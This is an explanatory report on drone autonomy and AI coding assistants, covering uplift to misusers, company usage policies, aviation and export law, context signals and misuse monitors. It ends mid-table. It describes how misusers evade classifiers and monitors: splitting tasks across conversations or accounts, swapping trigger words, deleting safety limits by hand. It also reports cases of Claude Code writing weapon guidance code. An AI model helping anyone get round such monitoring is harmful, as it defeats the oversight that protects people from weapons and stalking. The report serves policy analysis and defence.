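Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the best closed models. On this evidence, someone refused by those models can't download an equally capable one for difficult guidance work. No model consistently solved the hardest settings, and all the flights were simulated, which Anthropic calls a clear limitation.

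The gap probably matters much less for ordinary following. Following was among the easier sub-tasks in Drone-Bench, and an open-weight model can start from one of the free programs. Refusing to write a follow mode is therefore likely to do little more than inconvenience someone who wants to misuse it.

The developer of an open-weight model can't refuse requests once people have downloaded the model, but can choose beforehand what to train it on. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This would be much harder to do for drones. A developer can recognise much of the material about cyberattacks by its subject, but a drone that follows a person relies on object detection, camera geometry and feedback control. Texts about factory robots, driver assistance and cameras that keep a speaker in the frame cover the same subjects. A model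 trained without any of this material would be a poor assistant for engineers in general.

Removing only the texts that mention drones would spare those engineers but achieve little. A model that can apply feedback control can derive how to keep a cyclist in frame, since the calculation needs only multiplication and division. When nobody had supplied the camera's tilt, Fable 5 derived it from a tiled floor. The user could also paste the missing manual into the conversation or train the downloaded model on it.

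The method is more likely to work for fuzing and for arming explosives. Few civil projects need that material, and it would be harder for a model to reconstruct from general engineering knowledge.

### Public parts and the skill to join them

The argument that AI assistants add little is based on how much anyone can already buy or download, and it is strongest for people with technical skills. Wenus and Lukoszko, the engineers whose drone chased people in 2024, said in Live Science that they needed only a few hours to build it, and AI coding tools were much weaker then. If an assistant had refused to help builders like them, it might have delayed the drone by only an afternoon.

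But free software components may not work together without changes. A face recogniser from one project and an obstacle map from another may use different units, need different cameras or run at different speeds. Somebody has to find and fix these mismatches and diagnose any crashes. Anthropic argues that the expertise to write such flight code has been scarce and expensive, and that more groups will be able to develop precise weapons as models remove this bottleneck. It adds that access to materials and manufacturing equipment will remain an important constraint for now. Its investigators have also found people who successfully used models for this kind of work. Those people evidently found the help useful, but this doesn't show what they could have built without it.

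There is little evidence either way about people with no skills. Burke, Holder and the Andon Labs team were all technical experts, and Gorpynich could write the software around the model. *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes an unskilled reporter who struggled for months despite a chatbot's instructions. The reporter's failure is consistent with the idea that software is only one of a beginner's problems, though a single case can't prove it.

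AI assistants may help people most when their skills fall between a beginner's and an engineer's. A hobbyist who can assemble, repair and fly a drone but can't program lacks the skill a coding agent supplies, as does a farmer with a good drone and no programmer. No test has yet measured how much such people gain, and one that did would be more useful than another demonstration by an expert.

Uplift also depends on the function being added. It is close to zero for flying a route, which free autopilots already do, and small for following a person the user can point out. It is larger for a program that searches unfamiliar rooms for one particular face, because the builder must make several difficult parts work together. Among the tasks in these tests, it is probably largest for guidance onto a moving target, where the best closed models are well ahead of the open-weight one.

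A capable misuser therefore loses very little when an assistant refuses to write route or follow code, but weapon guidance is still hard to get elsewhere. It is uncertain how long this will remain true. In Drone-Bench, Fable 5's average run was about as good as the best single runs of earlier models at the beginning of 2026. If open-weight models improve at a similar pace, a developer that bases its refusals on uplift will have to repeat the comparison every few months.

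## What company rules and the law forbid

AI companies' usage policies take little account of how much a model's help adds to what a user could do alone. They ban the same uses for a beginner as for an engineer who needs no help. Aviation law covers the flight and what the aircraft carries, while export law covers who receives the software. A program written by a model can therefore comply with the AI company's policy and still be illegal to use in flight.

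### Anthropic's ban on weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on November 12, 2026, mentions drones by name. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including users of the chat app and the coding agent Claude Code, and the customers of businesses that build on the model. Anyone who builds or runs an agent is also responsible for what it does through its tools. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a customer therefore can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

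The section on weapons prohibits, among other things:

- developing or modifying weapons and other systems, "including retrofitted hardware", that are designed to deliver lethal or destructive force;
- writing software for weapons, including targeting, fire control (the calculations and commands for aiming and firing) and engagement, which means the attack itself;
- putting weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles, and developing systems to deliver weapons.

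The words "retrofitted hardware" cover the most likely misuse, which is modifying a store-bought drone. The software clause matters most for a coding agent. Someone who asks Claude only for the program that chooses which vehicle to attack breaks the rule, even without mentioning the explosive.

These rules all depend on purpose. A parcel gripper isn't designed to deliver destructive force, and a cycling program that computes where its "target" is has nothing to do with a weapon. The policy doesn't ban detection, following or load release as such, so it doesn't prohibit civil code just because hostile code has the same functions. But somebody still has to work out the purpose of each request.

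### How the wording became specific

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy since September 2023. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6 of that year, banned making, designing or distributing weapons, explosives and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", but did not mention drones. The September 2025 version added "weaponization and delivery processes", according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*. That wording fits drones better but still didn't name them. Anthropic's announcement of that version, *Usage policy update* (2025), dealt with hacking, politics and police work and did not mention the weapons change.

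Drones, retrofitted hardware, targeting and fire control appear for the first time in the 2026 weapons section. The new text refers to destructive as well as lethal force, so it covers a drone meant to burn down an empty warehouse.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and attributes some to misuse the company saw in the previous year. Anthropic had found six cases of people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code, then test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The Russian cases included freelancers working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones. Anthropic's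 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as notable rather than typical and reports that the company disrupted the activity in every one.

The 2024 rule already prohibited armed drones, and the 2026 wording mostly closes loopholes. For example, a freelancer who wrote only the targeting code for a swarm could have argued under the 2024 rule that software isn't a weapon. That argument is hard to make under the 2026 wording.

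Enforcement has also become stricter. Rijo notes that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation and now reserves it when it suspects one, though it has added warnings and limits to the possible penalties. This could affect honest drone builders, whose code for following a subject may look suspicious, but under the policy, triggering an automatic block is not in itself a violation. Anthropic has also introduced new classifiers, programs that screen what passes through the model, to block weapons and surveillance misuse. It is unknown how often these measures affect drone projects. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation.

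### The ban on tracking people

A program that only follows somebody may break surveillance rules even though it isn't a weapon. Anthropic forbids tracking a person's location, movements or biometrics (bodily features such as a face), or tracking their property, without that person's consent. The ban covers both live tracking and analysis of old data, and it lists facial recognition as an example. It also covers building or improving tools designed for such surveillance, so a programmer can break the rule by writing the code, even without flying the drone.

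Tracking that people have agreed to is exempt, as are consumer apps in which the user has opted in. A cyclist can film their own ride, and a rancher can look for their own stray cattle.

Search and rescue is a harder case, because a child lost in a forest can't consent. The 2024 version let police use Claude to analyse data for locating missing persons. The 2026 version has no such sentence, and its list of exceptions doesn't include rescue. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had simplified its rules on police work without changing what they allowed, so the older permission may still apply in practice. A detector that marks any human shape arguably doesn't target an individual. Anthropic is unlikely to want to hinder rescuers, but a mountain rescue team would have to rely on an interpretation of the policy.

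### When Claude's output moves the drone

Separate requirements apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without a person approving it first. Anthropic's list of "high-risk physical actions" includes steering a drone through airspace or in a place where people may be present. It also includes dispensing hazardous chemicals at levels that could injure someone. The user must then provide:

- a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time;
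- equipment that stops or holds a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails;
- operating limits, such as speed or area, that the equipment or a separate controller enforces independently of the model.

Instructing Claude to stay inside the field wouldn't meet the last requirement, because Claude could misread the instruction or somebody could persuade it to ignore the instruction. A geofence that the autopilot enforces would meet it, and so would the software layer that could reject Claude's moves in Gorpynich's experiment.

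The safe state is harder to define for a drone than for a factory robot, which can freeze. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and one that lands where it is may come down on a road. The builder has to choose between hovering, landing and flying home, and the right choice depends on the site.

These conditions apply only to permitted uses, so an armed drone is still banned even if a person can stop it. Anthropic is also previewing a Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers.

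The requirements don't apply to most help with drone code, because they exclude cases where Claude generates plans, code, waypoints or commands and a qualified person reviews them before the equipment carries them out. Anthropic considers reviewers qualified if they have the training or experience to judge that kind of output and any licence the law requires. For example, the exclusion covers an engineer who reads a follow program before loading it onto the drone.

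A farmer who can't read Python and lets a coding agent install its program straight onto the drone's companion computer probably falls outside the policy's exclusion for work reviewed by a qualified person. The same farmer may be qualified to review a list of waypoints on a map, because that takes knowledge of the field and its power lines. The policy doesn't specify how thorough a review has to be, which matters once a coding agent has produced thousands of lines. The exclusion lifts only these safety requirements, so code for a weapon remains forbidden even if an expert has reviewed it carefully.

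Another exclusion covers consumer devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Spinning propellers can cut people, so few drones would qualify.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other developers' rules are shorter. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024, and the terms of Llama 4, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025.

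| Company | Weapons | Watching people | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapon design, weapon software or arming of drones | No tracking without consent, and no building of tools for it | Some may negotiate different limits by contract |
| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons, conventional ones included | No monitoring of private information without authorisation; no live biometric identification in public for police | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
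| Google | No help with violence, terrorism or illegal activity, in general terms | No tracking or monitoring without consent | No separate rule, but Google may make exceptions for a large public benefit |
| Meta | No military use or weapon development | No processing of private or biometric data without a legal right | US agencies and their contractors have had permission since November 2024 |

A program that follows a particular person without their consent clearly breaks Anthropic's and Google's rules. OpenAI's rule covers private information, and it is debatable whether that includes a person's walk down a public street. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave rather than what customers may do. Under the 2025 versions, models must not help with mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, but most smaller cases are left to their judgement.

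Two of these companies have relaxed their position on military work. OpenAI dropped a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons. Google revised its principles in February 2025 to remove a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Meta's strict terms even forbid using Llama to operate "transportation technologies", which could be read to cover a parcel drone. But Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so the terms mainly deter companies that worry about being sued. Some open-weight models have no such restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that sets no limits on use.

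### The voice-controlled rifle

OpenAI enforced its weapons rule in a widely reported case in January 2025. An engineer known online as STS 3D had connected a rifle on a motorised mount to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service that lets programs hold spoken conversations with a model. In a video, the engineer said an attack was coming from two directions, and the mount turned and fired. OpenAI told the magazine Futurism that it had spotted the violation and ordered the developer to stop before the magazine contacted it. Its policies at the time barred people from using its services to develop weapons or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety.

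The model turned speech into aiming movements, which simpler software could also have done. OpenAI cut off the engineer because of the project's purpose. A test based on how much the model added to what the engineer could do without it might well have let the project continue.

This was also an easy case because the rifle was in plain view and the builder posted videos of it. Code that turns a motorised mount left or right on a spoken command would look like a camera project if nobody mentioned the rifle.

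### Aviation law

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" in the United States, unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. The definition of a dangerous weapon comes from criminal law and covers almost anything that is used to cause death or serious injury, or that could readily do so. The act set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 for each violation.

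Section 363 concerns operating a drone, so writing code doesn't violate it. It also concerns what the drone carries, so it might not cover an empty drone that somebody has programmed to fly into a person, though assault laws would.

Rules about keeping a drone in sight affect many more requests. Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones in commercial use, requires the pilot to be able to see the aircraft, and operators have needed a waiver to fly it out of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. If a rancher asks for help making a drone search a whole valley for cattle, the request is harmless in purpose but could easily lead to an illegal flight, because the rancher will soon lose sight of the drone.

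In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 places low-risk flights in an "open" category that needs no prior permission. The pilot must keep the drone in view, and the drone may not drop anything or carry dangerous goods. It may fly a pre-programmed route, but the pilot must be able to intervene throughout any flight. The sight rule has an exception for "follow-me mode" within 50 metres, but the regulation defines this mode as following the remote pilot, so a drone that follows anyone else doesn't qualify. Operators generally need authorisation from their national authority to exceed these limits.

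Both jurisdictions also require many drones to broadcast their identity and position, which is known as remote identification. In the US, this rule applies to most drones that must be registered. The signal helps police find the person flying a drone, but it doesn't show what the software is doing. A user who asks an assistant to disable the signal is usually asking for help breaking the law.

### Export controls

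Export law can apply to the code itself. A developer may need a licence to send controlled software abroad or to show controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The US Commerce Department controls certain drones built to fly out of the operator's sight for longer periods, and some of their software.

The State Department's Munitions List is stricter. In 2024, it included drone flight control systems "with swarming capability", which it explained as drones interacting to avoid collisions and stay together. Read literally, that definition covers a fleet of crop-spraying drones. Both regimes generally exempt material that is already public, so contributors to an open-source autopilot face less legal risk than a company selling closed code. An assistant can't tell from a request for coordination code where the software will end up, and the exporter is responsible for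 obtaining a licence. Anthropic separately bans using Claude to get round export controls on weapons.

### Three requests under the rules

Suppose a fruit grower asks for a program that makes a drone fly in strips over an orchard and spray fungicide. None of the four companies' policies targets spraying. Anthropic's physical-action requirements don't apply if the grower or an adviser properly reviews the route and the code. They do apply if Claude steers the drone live, because the drone moves through airspace and may be dispensing a hazardous chemical.

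The law is stricter. An American grower needs FAA certification for agricultural aircraft operations and usually a pesticide licence. In the EU, spraying falls outside the open category, and a separate directive bans aerial pesticide spraying except when authorities grant an exemption. The grower is responsible for meeting all these requirements, so the assistant can write the program and mention them. It still has to judge whether someone who knows fungicides but not code counts as a qualified reviewer.

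In another request, a user uploads a person's photograph and name and asks for a drone that will find and follow that person. Anthropic's and Google's policies allow this if the person has consented, for instance because they are making a film with the user. Without consent, the policies forbid it, and stalking law may also apply. But the assistant has only the user's word that the person consented. A stalker could easily lie about this, and the rules don't specify how much evidence is enough.

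The third request is for a mechanism that releases unspecified cargo in flight. Anthropic's ban on weapons delivery systems doesn't cover it, since nothing indicates a weapon. In the US, Part 107 permits drops that create no undue hazard to people or property, but section 363 would apply if the load were a dangerous weapon. The EU's open category forbids dropping even a bag of seed, so a European user needs permission whatever the cargo is. None of these texts requires the user to tell the assistant what the drone will carry, so an assistant that wants to know has to ask and then decide whether to believe the answer.

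### Companies that make weapons lawfully

Some requests for weapon software come from people who break no law. A small company with a government licence may build drones that ram attack drones before they reach a city. Anthropic doesn't exclude any industry, so this company could use Claude for its payroll, but not to write the drones' guidance software, because the weapons section makes no exception for defence. The computer security section, by contrast, permits authorised testing, and customers can apply to be verified for help that the safeguards would otherwise block.

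Since at least 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed it to adapt its restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Private developers don't have this option, but even for governments the flexibility has limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) cites Anthropic's refusal to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still wrote that it remained ready to support US national security, so the dispute was over particular uses, not all military work.

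People who think AI companies should serve lawful developers argue that elected governments should decide who may make arms, and that these companies have no mandate to overrule them. They can point to Ukraine, where private firms write much of the software used to defend the country. A blanket ban also most affects those who obey it, because licensed companies read the terms and go elsewhere, while the Russian freelancers signed up anyway and worked until Anthropic caught them.

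Defenders of the ban reply that an AI company sees only an account and some text, and can't inspect a factory or follow the code after delivery. If the ban had an exception for "defence", people seeking to misuse the code would claim it. Guidance code for hitting a drone may also need little change to hit a car. A government contract at least identifies the customer and the legal authority for the work, unlike a start-up's description of itself.

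False claims are a good reason to check who the developer is, as Anthropic already does for security researchers and life scientists. The policy includes no such programme for weapons, so a small interceptor company has to work through a government customer or write its guidance code with a different model.

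## Signals that separate civil work from weapon work

An assistant must rely on context signals to apply rules that depend on a user's purpose. A context signal is anything in a request, project, conversation or account that makes a civil or hostile purpose more likely. For example, photographs of cattle in the project folder make a civil purpose more likely, while a request to remove the drone's abort command makes a hostile one more likely.

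The strength of a signal depends on how much more often it occurs with one purpose than with the other. This is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of hostile requests that show the signal divided by the share of innocent requests that show it. If 40 percent of hostile requests and 20 percent of innocent ones asked for a drone that follows people, the ratio would be 2, so such a request would be slightly more suspicious than average. A signal with a ratio of 1 doesn't help tell the two purposes apart, and a ratio below 1 makes a civil purpose more likely.

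Even a strong signal is of little use if someone planning misuse can easily fake or hide it. The strengths in this table are rough judgements based on how drone projects work, not measurements.

| Where | Signal | Points to | Strength | How easy to fake or hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A harmless purpose in the user's words | Civil use | Weak | Very easy to fake |
| Request | A stated wish to injure or destroy | Hostile use | Very strong | Very easy to hide |
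| Request | Following livestock, a boat or the user | Civil use | Moderate | Easy to fake |
| Request | Following one person from a photograph | Stalking or attack | Moderate, or strong without consent | Consent is easy to fake |
| Request | No mention of what the drone will drop | Hostile use | Very weak | Easy to hide by naming any load |
| Files | Crop maps or labelled animal pictures | Civil use | Moderate | Takes some work to fake |
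| Files | A careful test plan | Civil use | Weak | An AI model can write one |
| Files | Code that sets off a charge | Hostile use | Very strong | Easy to keep elsewhere |
| Conversation | A purpose that shifts towards people | Hostile use | Weak to moderate | Easy to hide in a new conversation |
| Conversation | Removing distance, confirmation and abort together | Hostile use | Strong | The user can delete the lines by hand |
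| Account | A long record of matching civil work | Civil use | Moderate | Slow to fake, but thieves can take over an account |
| Account | A verified identity or institution | Civil use | Moderate | Hard to fake |

### What the user asks for

Anthropic's guidance for Claude says to give some weight to a user's stated purpose, even though Claude usually can't verify it. Such claims make some interpretations of a request more likely than others. The guidance adds that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for any harm.

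The guidance also suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If 1,000 people asked for a drone that finds "a moving target" and follows it, most would probably be hobbyists, students and film-makers. Refusing them all would barely hinder the few with bad intentions, since follow code is free. But the guidance says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would cause harm. The right response therefore depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it could be.

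A stated wish to hurt someone is much stronger evidence than a stated harmless purpose, because few people would invent it. In the guidance's example, Claude explains how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. If that person then claims to be joking, Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation. However, only careless people reveal a harmful intent this way, since anyone more careful would not mention it.

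The object the drone should follow is a better signal than the stated purpose, because it affects the code. Someone who asks for a cattle detector but secretly wants to track something else would still have to change the program. If the request is to follow a particular person, the main worry is stalking, and the important question is whether that person has agreed.

Many users don't mention what the drone will drop, since the code rarely depends on it. A specific requirement, such as landing a float beside a swimmer, makes a civil purpose somewhat more believable. A request for the load to cause damage where it lands is strong evidence of a weapon.

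### Ordinary words that sound hostile

Drone manuals use many violent-sounding words. "Target" is a term in computer vision, and PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* also uses it for a point on the map where the pilot sends the drone. To "track" an object means to recognise it from one picture to the next. The "payload" is whatever the drone carries, often a camera, and programmers also use the word for the contents of a data message.

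"Kill" usually refers to a safety feature. A kill switch stops the motors at once, such as when a drone is out of control. NXP's drone kit instructions recommend setting one up in *Safety*. One of the emergency actions in PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* "kills the motors", and the autopilot can also "terminate" a flight that crosses a geofence, perhaps by opening a parachute. A request to remove a kill switch is more worrying than a request to add one, which probably comes from someone being careful.

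Even a sentence that mentions both people and arming can be harmless. ArduPilot's *Arming the motors* warns pilots to make sure everybody is clear of the propellers before arming the drone.

A filter for these words would flag a large share of ordinary drone projects and miss a careful misuser, who could write "subject" instead of "target" and "parcel" instead of "payload". The likelihood ratio of such words is probably close to 1, and it could be below 1 if misusers avoid them more than honest builders do. Misusers have a reason to avoid them because plain wording can still trigger a refusal.

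### What the project files show

Project files are usually better evidence than the user's description, because they are harder to fake and should be consistent with each other. In a real cattle project, the labelled pictures, list of object classes, flying height and pasture map would all match each other. Labelling pictures by hand, as Torrente and colleagues did, takes time. Someone planning misuse could download a public set of cattle pictures instead, but might not bother to make the rest of the project match.

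An agent should look more closely when a project's files are inconsistent. If the folder contains pictures of cattle but the program reacts only to people, the pictures may be a disguise. They may also be left over from an earlier project, or the program may be a safety feature that keeps the drone away from farm workers. The agent can often tell which explanation is right by reading what the program does after it detects someone.

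A test plan with an empty field, a geofence and a pilot ready to take over is limited evidence of a responsible builder, because an AI model can write a convincing plan in a minute and people who build weapons also test them.

Code that sets off an explosive is very strong evidence of a weapon, but its absence is only weak evidence of innocence. Suppose that 30 percent of hostile projects and 1 in a million innocent ones contained such code. These figures are invented, but they show the difference:

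ratio if the code is present = 30% ÷ 0.0001% = 300,000

ratio if it is absent = 70% ÷ 99.9999% = about 0.7

Finding the code would be almost conclusive evidence of a hostile purpose, but its absence would make one only slightly less likely, because many misusers would keep that code in a folder the agent never sees.

### Changes during a conversation

Suppose a user asks for a program to film a friend on a bicycle, then wants it to recognise a person from a photograph, and finally asks to remove the drone's minimum distance from its subject. Each request could be innocent, since the friend may be riding in a group and the user may want a closer shot. The requests are more suspicious together, particularly if the user stops mentioning filming.

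Projects also change for ordinary reasons, and builders often switch off a limit that interferes with a test. In PX4, the maximum flight time and the function that shuts the drone down in flight are off by default, so their absence from a project is not evidence of its purpose. PX4 also lets users choose the flight modes in which the drone ignores a lost radio link.

Deliberately removing a safety limit is a stronger sign of weapon work than never having had one. The sign is strongest when a user takes a program that follows people and removes the distance it keeps from them, the human confirmation and every way to abort. An assistant should give less weight to a single removal that fixes a specific error message. People who intend misuse can hide the pattern by starting a new conversation for each change, or by deleting the limits from the finished code themselves.

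### Remote identification and satellite positioning

A request to turn off remote identification, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, is ambiguous. The person asking might be planning an attack. PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration* explains that the autopilot won't start the motors if the drone's remote identification isn't ready, so a builder with a faulty module on the workbench might well ask how to get around that check too.

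Whether the user is testing on a bench or flying outdoors matters more than the request. ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* tells users never to disable the checks except for bench testing, and to fix any problem before flying. An assistant can help with a bench test, ideally with the propellers off, and decline to help someone fly outdoors without broadcasting the position signal the law requires. It doesn't have to decide in either case whether the user is building a weapon. Most people who want to fly without the signal probably dislike broadcasting their position or don't want to pay for a module, and some attackers would never mention the signal at all.

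Flying without satellite positioning is even weaker evidence. PX4 won't arm a drone's motors without a GPS lock in modes that need its global position, so people who fly indoors need an alternative. The PX4 manual lists several, including optical flow, which estimates movement from pictures of the ground. A request for a drone that can fly through GPS jamming is more suspicious, but a farmer near a border where an army uses jammers has the same need. A tunnel survey or a warehouse plan in the project would make a civil purpose much more likely.

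### What the account adds

A user who has worked on crop maps for two years is less likely to be using a farm as a cover story than someone who just opened an account. Treating a new account as suspicious would be unfair, though, since every honest beginner has one. Criminals can also steal or buy old accounts.

A verified identity is harder to fake. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, some Claude users now have to show a physical government ID to the verification company Persona. The check may appear when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine safety measures. This should deter people who don't want their names connected to what they build. But an ID check can't reveal what they intend, and someone with no criminal record can still plan an attack.

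### Why most flags would be false

If very few requests to add autonomy to drones are hostile, even a good detector will flag mostly harmless ones. How many of the flagged requests are really hostile therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all such requests that are hostile. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure that share, so the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is hostile. A detector catches 95 percent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. For 10 million requests, the sums are:

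hostile requests = 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

hostile requests flagged = 95% of 100 = 95

innocent requests flagged = 1% of 9,999,900 = about 100,000

Only about 1 flag in 1,050 is correct. If the company banned every flagged user, it would ban about a thousand innocent people for each misuser.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how strong the evidence would have to be. It is simplest with odds:

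odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before a flag, the odds that a request has a hostile purpose are 1 to 99,999. The detector's likelihood ratio is 95% ÷ 1%, or 95, so the odds after a flag are 95 to 99,999. For a hostile purpose to be more likely than not, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 99,999. A detector that caught 95% of hostile requests would reach that ratio only if it flagged fewer than about 1 in 105,000 innocent requests.

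Several weaker signals can together reach the same strength, because independent likelihood ratios multiply. Five signals that are each ten times as common in hostile requests give a combined ratio of 100,000, which is just enough. But signals are seldom independent in practice. High speed, no minimum distance and a "person" class may all come from one decision to build a chasing game, as Wenus did. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

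The base rate also depends on which function the user wants. Hostile requests for spraying routes are probably extremely rare. For a riskier combination, such as dropping a load on a person the drone has recognised, the same detector's flags would be right about 9 percent of the time if 1 in 1,000 requests were hostile, and about half the time if 1 in 100 were. Hostile requests for code that sets off explosives may be so common that no further evidence is necessary. An assistant should therefore consider the function before it looks for suspicious context.

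### Classifiers that screen every exchange

Some classifiers check every exchange between a user and a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version refused 0.38 percent of real traffic, and the new one flagged 0.05 percent in a trial.

The system first checks every exchange with a classifier that needs very little compute and reads values the model has already computed while writing its answer. Anything suspicious goes to a more capable classifier that needs more compute. The first classifier can be overcautious because it doesn't block anyone by itself. The system also judges each answer together with the question, since some answers look harmless on their own. That would be useful for drones too, because code that opens a gripper is hard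 to judge without the request that led to it.

If a drone classifier matched that 0.05 percent and caught 95 percent of hostile requests, it would flag about 5,000 innocent requests out of 10 million, along with 95 hostile ones. About 1 flag in 54 would be correct, compared with 1 in 1,050 in the earlier example. A rate that low is probably harder to achieve for drones, because cyclists, farmers and rescuers all ask for code that follows a moving object, while few people have an innocent reason to discuss how to make a nerve agent.

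Good test results can also be misleading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rarer in the real world than in a test designed to study it. Its tests allowed monitors to flag up to 10 percent of harmless cases, which would mean a million false alarms in the illustration above. The paper warns that high scores don't show that these monitors are ready to block real users.

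Coding agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because the harm may lie in a series of actions instead of one message. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested four AI monitors, and each caught a smaller share of harmful computer tasks than of harmful prompts. Detection generally got worse without the agent's written reasoning, which the monitors used to infer the agent's goal.

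### Harmful tasks split into harmless parts

Someone building a weapon can ask for code that makes a drone follow a target in one conversation and code that makes it release a load in another, so neither conversation shows the whole project. A company has to review the account's conversations together to notice this.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and has an AI model judge them together. The tests used questions about biology and cybersecurity. The researchers scored each detector on how well it ranked harmful cases above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model's score rose from 0.71 when it judged prompts separately to 0.86 when it had the user's history. But false alarms rose significantly when the attacker mixed in many harmless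 questions.

Another method records what users have received and ignores what they say they want. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that users can easily disguise their intentions but that the assistant's output is harder to disguise. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. A model then reads the assistant's answers in every conversation and notes which components they supplied. Magnet combines these notes into one list per account and flags the account when the list covers enough of an attack. Harmless chat and repeat requests for the same component add nothing to the list.

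In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75 percent of the attacks, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6 percent. The test set was balanced, unlike real traffic. If that means half the scenarios were attacks, the published scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6 percent of the harmless ones. Magnet was then about 21 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless scenario, and that ratio is far too low to justify an accusation when 1 user in 100,000 is hostile.

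Magnet would also be harder to use for drones than for the phishing kits and firebombs in the study. The obvious components of an armed drone are code for flying a route, detecting people, following them and releasing a load, and a volunteer building a rescue drone might collect all four in a week. The list would only help if it included something civil projects rarely need, such as code for a fuze, but that code is suspicious enough on its own.

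Monitors also have trouble timing their alarms. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work and checked when each monitor first raised an alarm. For split tasks, the best-timed monitor in their main results first raised an alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the harm was complete in only about half the cases. Most badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. In a drone project, an early alarm might interrupt someone who has only asked for an ordinary follow mode.

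The monitors meant to judge the agent's actions also flagged transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step and did no harm. With most of the models tested, they flagged 28 to 48 percent of these transcripts. A company that counted such flags against a user's account would penalise people whose requests the assistant had already refused.

Magnet assumes that each misuser has a single account. Anthropic's usage policy forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, but the company still has to discover that the accounts are linked. Isak and Dressman suggest comparing payment details, devices or network addresses. This would catch more people who split their work across accounts, but the company would also collect more information about everyone else.

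### Anthropic's programme for security professionals

Instead of trying to infer a user's purpose, a company can ask for proof in advance. Anthropic already does this in cybersecurity, where the same code can test a system or break into it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens some of Claude's automatic blocks for people and organisations it has checked. Since October 2026, it has had three levels:

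- Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and confirming security flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. It allows up to 75 users, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
- Specialized Access is for authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

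Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work. For Red Team Access, an in-house testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report.

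Members have to protect their accounts, since a stolen one would give a criminal the same access. Anthropic generally keeps their data to look for misuse. The usage policy still applies to members, and every level forbids causing physical damage. By default, approval covers only internal work, so a security firm needs separate permission to use its access for customers.

According to an October 2026 version of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may turn applicants down if it cannot confirm who they are or fears that someone will divert the capabilities to other uses. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

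### What a drone programme would check

The cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so membership wouldn't help a drone builder. A drone version could use many of the same checks:

| Cyber programme | Possible drone equivalent |
|---|---|
| Photo ID or business registration | The same, plus a pilot certificate or drone operator registration |
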